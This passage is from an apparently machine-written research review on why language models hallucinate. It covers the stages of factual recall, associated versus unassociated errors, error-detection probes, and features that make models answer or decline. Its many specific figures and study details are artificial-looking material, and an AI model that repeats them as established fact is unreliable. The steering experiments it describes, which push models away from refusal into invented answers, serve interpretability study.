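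When the right answer has the most total probability across its possible wordings, the model has recalled the fact well enough for it to reach the output scores, so a detector for missing knowledge would not flag the error. An error like the one about the cathedral involves the same internal knowledge as a correct reply and differs only at the choice of words, since the same hidden state would produce the right answer if the software added up the probabilities of each answer's wordings first. Adding them up wouldn't help in a case like Canberra and Sydney, so the difference from a correct reply must arise earlier, in the hidden states.

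## How facts are recalled in right and wrong answers

If the hidden states at the end of a prompt already favour Sydney over Canberra, the steps that produced those states caused the error. Researchers first traced these steps in correct answers, then looked for where the steps differ in incorrect ones.

### Three stages of recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Each prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model must supply the attribute that fits both. The experiments used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

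Their main method, attention knockout, stops the last token of the prompt from taking in information from chosen earlier tokens over several consecutive layers. If the probability of the answer falls, the model needed that information at that point. They also converted intermediate hidden states into token predictions, as though each were the last one. The results suggest three stages:

1. Early feedforward networks enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token with related attributes. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens at that position included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early feedforward networks reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.
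2. Information about the relation moves to the last token. Blocking it lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45%.
3. The last token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject, mostly through attention in later layers. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

For 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the final answer ranked first among all tokens in the output of at least one attention layer. In the subject's hidden state, it ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

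Cheang and colleagues describe the sequence slightly differently, with early layers enriching the subject, attention in the middle layers carrying information about the subject to the last token, and upper layers extracting the attribute. The roles of attention and feedforward networks also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention than in the feedforward networks.

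### Where errors arise

Recall could fail because the model never retrieves the right attribute (a failure of enrichment) or because it retrieves several and extracts the wrong one (a failure of extraction). Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, found both kinds of error in three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They converted the feedforward outputs at the subject's last token into token predictions and recorded the right answer's best rank in any layer. They classed an error as a failure of enrichment if the right answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), and as a failure of extraction otherwise.

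| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

A patching experiment supported the division. Lower feedforward networks contributed most to enrichment errors, and upper attention layers contributed most to extraction errors. The subject was also much more strongly associated with both the wrong answer and the right answer in extraction errors (1.69 and 1.17) than in enrichment errors (0.81 and 0.47), and the association with the wrong answer was the stronger one. The difference in confidence is less clear. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain when they made enrichment errors, but their average entropies suggest the opposite, since entropy was higher for extraction errors (4.76) than for enrichment errors (4.54).

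In both kinds of error, late attention favoured the right answer over other attributes less than it did when the model answered correctly. Some difference was almost inevitable, because the model would usually have given the right answer if attention had strongly favoured it. The difference therefore seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that an error can follow exactly the same route as a correct answer. Because the measurement is defined by the right answer, a detector that doesn't know that answer couldn't make it.

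In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict errors without knowing the right answer. They measured attention from the last token to the words that constrain the answer, such as the name in "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in". In Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy was higher when there was more attention to these words. Across more than 40,000 prompts, a linear classifier that used only these attention weights predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly worse. Combining the two usually worked best.

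The same attention weights also predicted how popular the player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. The classifier did better than popularity alone, but the extra information it used may still have been how well the model had learned the subject. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that attention doesn't explain every failure, since the models sometimes attended to the name and still got the answer wrong.

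### One association behind two answers

Cheang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2025 and was later revised, argue that such signals show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. In their own version of the Obama example, "Chicago" counts as right for the city where Obama studied and wrong for the city of birth. (Obama actually taught in Chicago, and went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The supposedly correct answer is itself a good example of an associated hallucination.)

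The experiment didn't use questions about cities. It asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, with 12,293 prompts in all. A program and a second language model marked the answers. The researchers then sorted the errors by blocking attention to the person's name and comparing the model's output probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

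JS(P, Q) = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are only two possible names for someone's father, and blocking lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.8 to 0.2. The divergence is 0.28. If blocking lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.25, the divergence is 0.002, so the person's name had little effect on the output.

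The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated hallucinations and the rest as unassociated.

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

To compare the groups, the researchers intervened at each stage of recall. They corrupted the hidden states at the subject, blocked attention from the last token to the subject, and corrupted the hidden states at the last token. In LLaMA-3-8B, the effect of each intervention on the output followed a similar pattern across layers for correct answers and associated errors, but was much weaker for unassociated errors.

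Other measurements also grouped associated errors with correct answers. The subject's hidden state vector was about as long in associated errors as in correct answers, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers in unassociated errors. At the last token, the hidden states of different prompts started out with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because the prompts share most of their wording. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, as information about each person reached that token, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors.

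Popularity, which the researchers measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, helps explain these differences. For the least popular people, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors could be a substantial share of what users see, because people often ask about well-known subjects. But even in the most popular group, they made up only 29% of errors.

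### Detecting the two kinds of error

The researchers then tested how well several signals distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The table gives average AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
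| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, although they contain no information about what the model computed. The best probe improved on this by only 0.06. Like the other signals, checking whether five sampled answers agreed detected unassociated errors better than associated ones, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.62.

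How well a model learned to refuse questions it would get wrong also depended on the kind of error. The researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore did not teach the model to tell associated errors from correct answers.

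Training on associated errors instead was less effective. The model refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. According to Cheang and colleagues, this is because the hidden states of unassociated errors cluster together, so the model can learn one pattern that covers most of them, while each associated error depends on the particular person.

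### How far the sorting explains the similarity

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect the recall of stored knowledge rather than truth. But they selected the associated errors for depending heavily on the subject, so these errors were bound to respond to blocked attention much as correct answers do. They concede this and treat the other two interventions as independent checks. Corrupting the subject's hidden states is not a very independent check, however, because information about the subject can reach the last token only through attention. If blocking attention to the subject changes an answer, corrupting the subject's hidden states will usually change it too.

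The rule probably also selects confident errors. If an output puts 0.8 on one name, that probability can drop a lot when the model loses access to the subject, while an output that spreads its probability thinly over many names may change little. Associated errors had low-entropy outputs, like correct answers, so it is not surprising that the answer's probability failed to separate the two groups. The result still matters to users, because a confidence threshold won't catch these errors, but the selection makes it weaker evidence that right and wrong answers share a mechanism.

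A fairer comparison would also sort the correct answers by how much they depend on the subject. Some must depend on it less than the average correct answer does, and these would have counted as unassociated had they been wrong. If a probe could separate right from wrong among answers that depend equally on the subject, at both high and low levels of dependence, it would be detecting something besides recall.

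The associated errors provide part of that test, and the best probe scored above chance, at 0.69 in LLaMA-3-8B (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). The equivalent probe in Mistral-7B scored 0.63 (0.61 to 0.65). Popularity and the answer's probability both scored close to 0.5 on the same task in LLaMA-3-8B, so neither alone explains the 0.69. The probe could be detecting a weak truth signal, or it could be detecting the type of question. If the model answers more accurately about fathers than about birth dates, a probe that detected only the question type would still score above 0.5. Separate results for each question type would help to settle this.

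The researchers also measured how well groups of hidden states separate, on a scale from −1 to 1. Associated errors and correct answers scored 0.002, which means they overlap almost completely on this measure, while unassociated errors and correct answers scored 0.397. But the measure uses every dimension of the hidden state, and two groups can overlap in nearly all of them and still differ along one direction. The probe's score of 0.69 shows that there is some difference of this kind. The probe used only the last layer, and other studies have found clearer signs of truth in the middle layers or at the tokens of the answer.

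*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) offers another reason to look beyond the flow of information from the subject. The study blocked attention from the question to everything after it and checked whether a truth probe's output changed. For some answers the output stayed the same, so the probe must have relied on information in the answer itself, which tracing the subject would miss.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) raises a different doubt about a shared mechanism. It found that models store word co-occurrences and factual associations in different layers. Resetting the upper layers after training removed the co-occurrences and helped the models learn the facts. A model might therefore use different layers to produce "Chicago" from a fact than from a co-occurrence. However, the experiments covered only facts that models learned after pretraining.

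### Planted and natural associations

Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by setting the strength of an association before they train the model. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* with invented profiles of 20,000 people, half of which they used for pretraining. Each profile had six attributes, such as birth city and employer, and a parameter ρ controlled how often the person's surname determined an attribute. At ρ = 0, the surname was uninformative. At ρ = 0.9, it determined the attribute 90% of the time, and otherwise the attribute was chosen at random.

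Some detectors, including linear probes and confidence measures, worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. These results are close to an independent replication of Cheang and colleagues' findings, and they are better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed only the strength of the association.

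Blocking a model's attention to a name can show that the name influenced the answer, but not that the model had learned anything about the person. If a model infers an unknown person's birthplace from their surname, blocking attention to the name would change the answer even though the model had no stored fact to recall. Some of the associated errors in LLaMA-3-8B could be guesses of this kind. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about citizenship because a model can often guess the answer from the form of a name, but a Japanese name might also prompt a model to guess a Japanese name for the person's father.

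Wang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in larger models on SimpleQA. As a substitute for ρ, they measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. The researchers could study GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 only through their outputs. Both models' stated confidence rose with overlap, as did the agreement among ten sampled answers. The researchers interpret this as growing confidence in wrong answers, but the averages appear to include right answers too, which probably also become more common as overlap rises.

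*Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that, for questions about films and songs, accuracy depended more on how often the question's subject and the right answer occur together than on the popularity of either. Relying on associations therefore usually works for a model, which may be why the cases where this fails are so hard to detect. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) did not measure associations, but it reports a similar difficulty. All four types of detector it tested, including probes of hidden states, performed significantly worse on errors that a model repeats across samples.

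### When associations compete

Errors driven by associations might still differ from correct answers in how several associations combine. Tong, Bai and colleagues tested this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), using questions that offer two candidate answers. In one, the model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Both recorded for Warner Bros., and only Stewart fits the second condition, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suspect that it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart.

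They tested such explanations on Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists. They replaced a keyword's input vector with an average one, which removes the keyword's meaning, and measured how far the model's preference between the candidates moved. The preference shifted by 0.45 on average for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. When asked to describe each candidate, the model also mentioned the keyword much more often for one than for the other, and the gap was about the same whether it had answered the question wrongly (0.34) or correctly (0.32). Both kinds of answer therefore involved strong associations, as Cheang and colleagues would expect.

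The difference was that keywords conflicted somewhat more often in wrong answers, where 19.3% of keyword pairs pushed the model towards opposite candidates, compared with 13.7% in right answers. The researchers used this conflict by removing the most influential keyword and having the model answer again. Wrong answers often changed to right ones, because the misleading association had been hiding better evidence, while right answers tended to become uncertain because the model had lost the evidence it needed.

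On questions where separate tests showed that the model had the necessary facts, a detector based on these changes reached an AUROC of 0.910. Reading the hidden states of associated errors gave only 0.69, though the tasks aren't directly comparable. With only two candidates, the change in preference is easy to measure, and a question such as "Who was this person's father?" may have no keyword to remove except the name. Still, the result suggests that right and wrong answers with equally strong associations can differ in how they respond to an intervention.

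A further experiment showed that training frequency can cause these preferences. Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people who shared some facts, then varied how often the extra training text linked one of those facts to one person rather than the other. In all three models, the preference shifted towards the more frequent link. From the lowest to the highest frequency setting, the measured preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

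The same kind of error also occurs in larger commercial models. One configuration of Claude that Hu and colleagues tested could recall both relevant facts for 76% of the questions about scientists, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These made up 61% of all its errors, while at most 5.5% could be due to the model lacking both facts. The questions were designed to set an association against a decisive fact, so the proportions would be different for ordinary questions. But the results suggest that the associated errors in LLaMA-3-8B aren't just a weakness of small models. If larger models are missing fewer facts, associated errors could make up a larger share of their mistakes.

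### Misconceptions and plain factual errors

Wrong answers can also differ in which parts of a model are active. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers on TruthfulQA, which asks about subjects on which people often hold misconceptions, with wrong answers on NQ-Open, which asks direct factual questions. The researchers grouped the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma2-2B, a small open Google model, into 270 "parcels" of features that tend to be active on the same tasks. They labeled each parcel according to what activates it, such as "Country Identification".

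On TruthfulQA, parcels with labels such as "Binary Fact-Check" were more active when the model answered truthfully, and parcels for looking up countries and celebrities were more active when it repeated a misconception. On NQ-Open, the lookup parcels were mostly more active in right answers. Some were still active in wrong answers, but they were less well coordinated. The country parcel was more active in wrong answers on TruthfulQA and in right answers on NQ-Open, by almost the same amount (39.3 and 39.7).

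This reversal fits the distinction between associated and unassociated errors. Active retrieval suggests a right answer when wrong answers come from missing knowledge, but the model can retrieve a popular falsehood just as actively as a fact. A detector that learned from NQ-Open to treat strong retrieval as a sign of correctness would therefore tend to label misconceptions as correct.

The finding that truthful answers involve more checking is less secure. The parcels' labels are interpretations, and the researchers recorded much of the activity while the model was writing its answer. A truthful reply to a misleading question often begins by denying something, so a "fact-check" parcel might respond to the wording of the denial rather than to an earlier check. Some of the differences are also statistically weak. If the researchers tested all 270 parcels without correcting for the number of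 tests, about 13 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and one of the parcels they highlighted had a p-value of 0.038. Multiple testing can't explain the difference for the celebrity parcel, which had a p-value of about 2 in a billion.

Sun and colleagues also used these patterns to detect errors. Their method's AUROC averaged 0.681 in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in the 9-billion-parameter instruct version across six sets of questions, higher than that of the methods they compared it with. Strengthening the parcels associated with truthful answers and suppressing those associated with errors improved accuracy on all three sets of questions they tried, so the patterns have some influence on the models' answers.

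## How a model decides whether to answer or decline

Some models, such as GPT-5-mini, decline many of the questions they would get wrong. This may be partly because models have features that respond to how familiar a name is. By strengthening or suppressing these features, researchers have made models decline questions they would normally answer and invent answers to questions they would normally decline.

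### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest, then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the last token of each name into features. Each feature got a separation score:

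score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

For example, a feature that activates on 90% of known films and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8 for films. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The top feature for known entities activated on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top feature for unknown entities activated on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". In Gemma 2 2B, the features that separated the two groups best appeared from about layer 9 onwards.

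The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected refusals in the instruct model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the instruct model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost all of them. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell a lot. They conclude that training the model to decline used a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. However, strengthening a feature meant adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

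The same features influence recall. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, even when the name was famous, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. The affected attention heads included the ones that extract facts about the subject. This could help explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models were more accurate when they attended more to the name.

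These features can't show much about truth, partly because the researchers used the model's accuracy to define "known" and "unknown". In a separate experiment, they looked for features that distinguished right from wrong answers among the questions a model answered. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it probably represents something like uncertainty or missing information.

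### A default refusal and what suppresses it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how familiar names affect refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build each graph, they replaced the model's feedforward neurons with a dictionary of 30 million features that approximately reproduces their output. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and removed the features that mattered little. Because a graph describes the replacement model, they tested its predictions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original.

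One prompt asked for the sport of a person called Michael Batkin. When the researchers presented it as plain text to continue, without the format of a conversation, the model answered "Pickleball". In a conversation, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The graph for the apology suggests the following steps:

1. Features that respond to the conversation format activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
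2. The name "Michael Batkin" activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. Other features respond to the word "sport" and favour the name of a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the model begins to apologise.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The model then answered "Basketball".

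If this account is right, changing the "known answer" features should change whether the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on four questions:

| Question | Usual reply | Change to "known answer" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
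| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper that Karpathy didn't write | Suppressed | Eventually declines |

The last row concerns a natural error. Karpathy is well known for work on deep learning, and the model wrongly credited him with the famous deep learning paper "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. The researchers think the model didn't decline because it recognised the name, and that it produced a plausible guess because it couldn't recall a paper by Karpathy.

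Contrary to prediction, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Attribution graphs also don't show how the model's attention patterns are formed, so they can't explain why it attended to one word rather than another. The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Karpathy example therefore shows that errors can arise this way, but not how often they do.

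An independent test on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gave less clear results. It used prompts in English and Arabic. In the English test, 4,697 features were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin prompt at double strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer. But those features probably include much of what the model has learned about Jordan, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. Removing them from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect. The base model also didn't refuse by default, which is consistent with refusals coming from later training.

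In Arabic, the model's most likely location for the Eiffel Tower was Dubai. Adding the Eiffel Tower's features to a prompt about a made-up tower raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%. The method could therefore transfer a false association as well as a true one, though the post's experiments covered only three entities.

### Recognising a subject and checking an answer

The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku influences whether the model answers a question, based on whether the model recognises the question's subject. It does not test whether a particular answer is true. Models are more accurate about subjects they recognise, so the mechanism often gives the same result as such a test would.

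In a prompt that begins with "Michael Jordan", the hidden state at "Jordan" is the same whether the next words are "plays the sport of" or "was born in the city of", because a hidden state can't depend on later words. A feature at that position can reflect that the model has learned a lot about Jordan, but not whether it has learned his birthplace or whether the city it will name is correct. A gate at the end of the question could be more specific because the hidden state there can combine the name with the fact requested. The "known answer" features may do this to some extent, but they were active for Karpathy even though the model named the wrong paper. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a plausible guess based on the names involved.

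Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that even an excellent gate would miss many errors. If a gate stopped all of LLaMA-3-8B's unassociated errors and blocked none of its correct answers, the model would still give 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 associated errors, so 29% of its answers would be wrong. Only a check could catch those errors without also blocking correct answers about equally familiar people. The refusal training in the same study produced something close to a gate, since the model learned to decline most questions that would otherwise lead to unassociated errors, but not those that would lead to associated ones.

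### What a push towards refusal changes

Vladimir Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, from November 2026, tests how a refusal begins and whether the same hidden states can be used to predict which answers will be right. Kazei designed a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, and generated them with Google's Gemini. They cover well-known facts, obscure facts (such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars), and events after the models' training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 30% correctly, got 51% wrong and declined 19%. All 147 questions it declined were about recent events. It answered every obscure question about the past and got two thirds of them wrong.

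Kazei used linear probes to predict whether a model would decline a question or answer it wrongly. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model generated anything. On questions that the model declined or got wrong, the probe was more accurate than the best of four classifiers that used only the question's wording, subject and difficulty category. The margin was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. For Qwen, the margin was 9.6 points on questions about recent events alone, so the probe wasn't just detecting a recent date. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly, which left few wrong answers to compare with refusals. On two standard sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, a similar probe in Llama detected refusals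 with margins of 18 and 25 points.

In Qwen, the probe seems to detect how the reply will begin. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into token predictions, the top ten tokens were all versions of the word "as". Most of Qwen's refusals start with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

Kazei then pushed the hidden state along this direction once, at the last token of the question, and let the model write its reply normally. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind, with the size of each push expressed as a multiple of the hidden state's usual length.

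| Original reply | Outcome measured | Push away from refusal (1.2) | No push | Push towards refusal (0.9) | Push towards refusal (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Begins like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | Is correct | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

Pushing the hidden state towards refusal made nearly all the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became complete refusals. In the rest, the model wrote an opening such as "As of 2024" and then answered. Kazei got about the same proportion of complete refusals by making the reply start with those words, without changing the hidden state. The direction therefore appears to control the first token, with ordinary generation producing the rest.

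Pushing the model away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, but 93% of the correct answers stayed correct. So the push could remove a refusal without giving the model the missing fact or damaging the facts it had. Pushing the model towards refusal did more harm, since nearly half of the originally correct answers were no longer correct.

The results in other models were similar but less complete. In Gemma, pushes smaller than the hidden state turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into full refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for pushes in random directions. Much larger pushes raised the share to 87%. Llama gave only 12 wrong answers to test, too few for a firm result.

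Kazei also looked for the direction in a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. One feature was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers, and strengthening it made all 30 wrong answers in the test begin like refusals. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The features most associated with them concerned topics, phrasing and answer format. Kazei suggests that Qwen attempts an answer by default, and that the answer is wrong when the fact is missing.

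That would explain why errors might have no marker of their own, but the search covered only one layer of one model. The autoencoder came from the model's base version and captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states. A signal could lie in the other half or be spread across many features.

If Kazei is right, Qwen answers by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless something suppresses the refusal. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. That seems plausible, since base models rarely decline and developers have different incentives to penalize a model for saying "I don't know".

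### Whether the correct answers are readable too

Predicting a refusal is easier than predicting a correct answer, because the model itself produces the refusal, while correctness also depends on the world. On Kazei's 784 questions, the Qwen probe for correctness beat the text-based classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points, and by none at all among the obscure questions. Pushing along its direction had no consistent effect either. The trivia questions gave clearer results:

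| Model | Probe's margin on PopQA | Probe's margin on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

Llama declined far more questions than Qwen, so Llama's probe might have been detecting refusals. But when Kazei left the refusals out, the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. On questions from sets it wasn't trained on, Llama's probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes in Qwen and Gemma lost all of theirs.

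Model size doesn't seem to be the reason, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei points to a stage of Llama 3's training in which Meta generated refusals for questions that the model answered confidently but incorrectly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. But the models also differ in other ways, so a proper test would change only this stage of training.

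Llama's larger margins don't necessarily mean it has a truth signal. A classifier that sees only a question's wording has little information about how familiar the model is with a particular person or film, and a probe could gain much of its advantage by detecting that familiarity. The probe also read the hidden state before the model answered, so it may have been detecting an unusually good gate. Kazei notes that truth may be easier to read at the answer's tokens, as Orgad and colleagues found.

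The labels in this study are imperfect too. Qwen3-1.7B graded all the models' answers, including its own, though its grades agreed substantially with those of a stronger model that could search the web. An automated audit of the 400 questions about recent events flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise, and another 43 as ambiguous.

### Questions that have no answer

Questions with no correct answer are a useful test of whether models decline when they should. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters often tried to compute cot(−540°), which is undefined, or to run a text operation on a number. A single direction in their hidden states separated impossible questions from answerable ones. The paper attributes the failure to a poor match between this direction and the pathways models use to refuse harmful requests.

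The separation can appear in very early layers. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) compared matched pairs of prompts, to keep differences in wording from producing the result, and found that the signal peaked in layers 2 to 5. A signal that early is very unlikely to reflect a judgement of a finished answer.

Similar failures occur on ordinary questions, when the right answer can be read from a model's internal states but the model doesn't output it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studied these failures in eight models. It corrects an earlier version in which a mistake in reading the final hidden states distorted several numbers and one conclusion. A probe could pick out the first token of the right answer in 27 to 31% of failures, compared with 10 to 15% for a control trained on random labels. Artificially raising the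 support for that token made it the model's top prediction in 83 to 92% of failures, but only 31 to 38% of the full answers were then correct. As with Kazei's refusal openings, correcting the first token often didn't determine the rest of the reply.

More direct evidence for a weak link between recognising an unanswerable question and declining it comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The unanswerable ones had no definite answer, or came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information. Just before the reply, they measured

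margin = score of the top token that begins an answer − score of the top token that begins a refusal

A positive margin means that the model's top answering token is more probable than its top refusing token. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

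The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones (11 to 41%, depending on the model). Part of the problem could therefore be a badly placed threshold, as in Villuri and colleagues' logic experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by putting an adjustable gate on the output of every attention head and feedforward network. They trained the gates to make the margin larger for answerable questions and smaller for unanswerable ones. A median of about 5% of components mattered. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and components labelled as favouring refusal acted later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering. A small classifier that used the outputs of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the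 sign of the margin.

This result is harder to interpret because the labels reflect how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not whether it favours answering or refusing overall. According to the researchers' derivation, training tends to close a component's gate when the component favours answering more strongly on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The method labels these components as favouring refusal, which may explain why amplifying them, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models tried to answer.

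How weak the link looks also depends on the output measure and the questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats whether a question is answerable and whether an answer is correct as separate matters. It found that the probability of a model's answer predicted answerability poorly, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.67. Asking models whether they knew the answer worked much better for Gemma 2 2B (0.88) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.81), but not for the Qwen models (0.61 to 0.66). Probes of the hidden states did better than either method, but the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and differed in vocabulary, which a probe could exploit. When questions about real and made-up countries used the same templates, output confidence separated them with an AUROC of 0.90. Confidence failed mainly on real-world questions that the models readily answered, including questions with a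 false premise.

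## Neurons and internal states that push a model towards error

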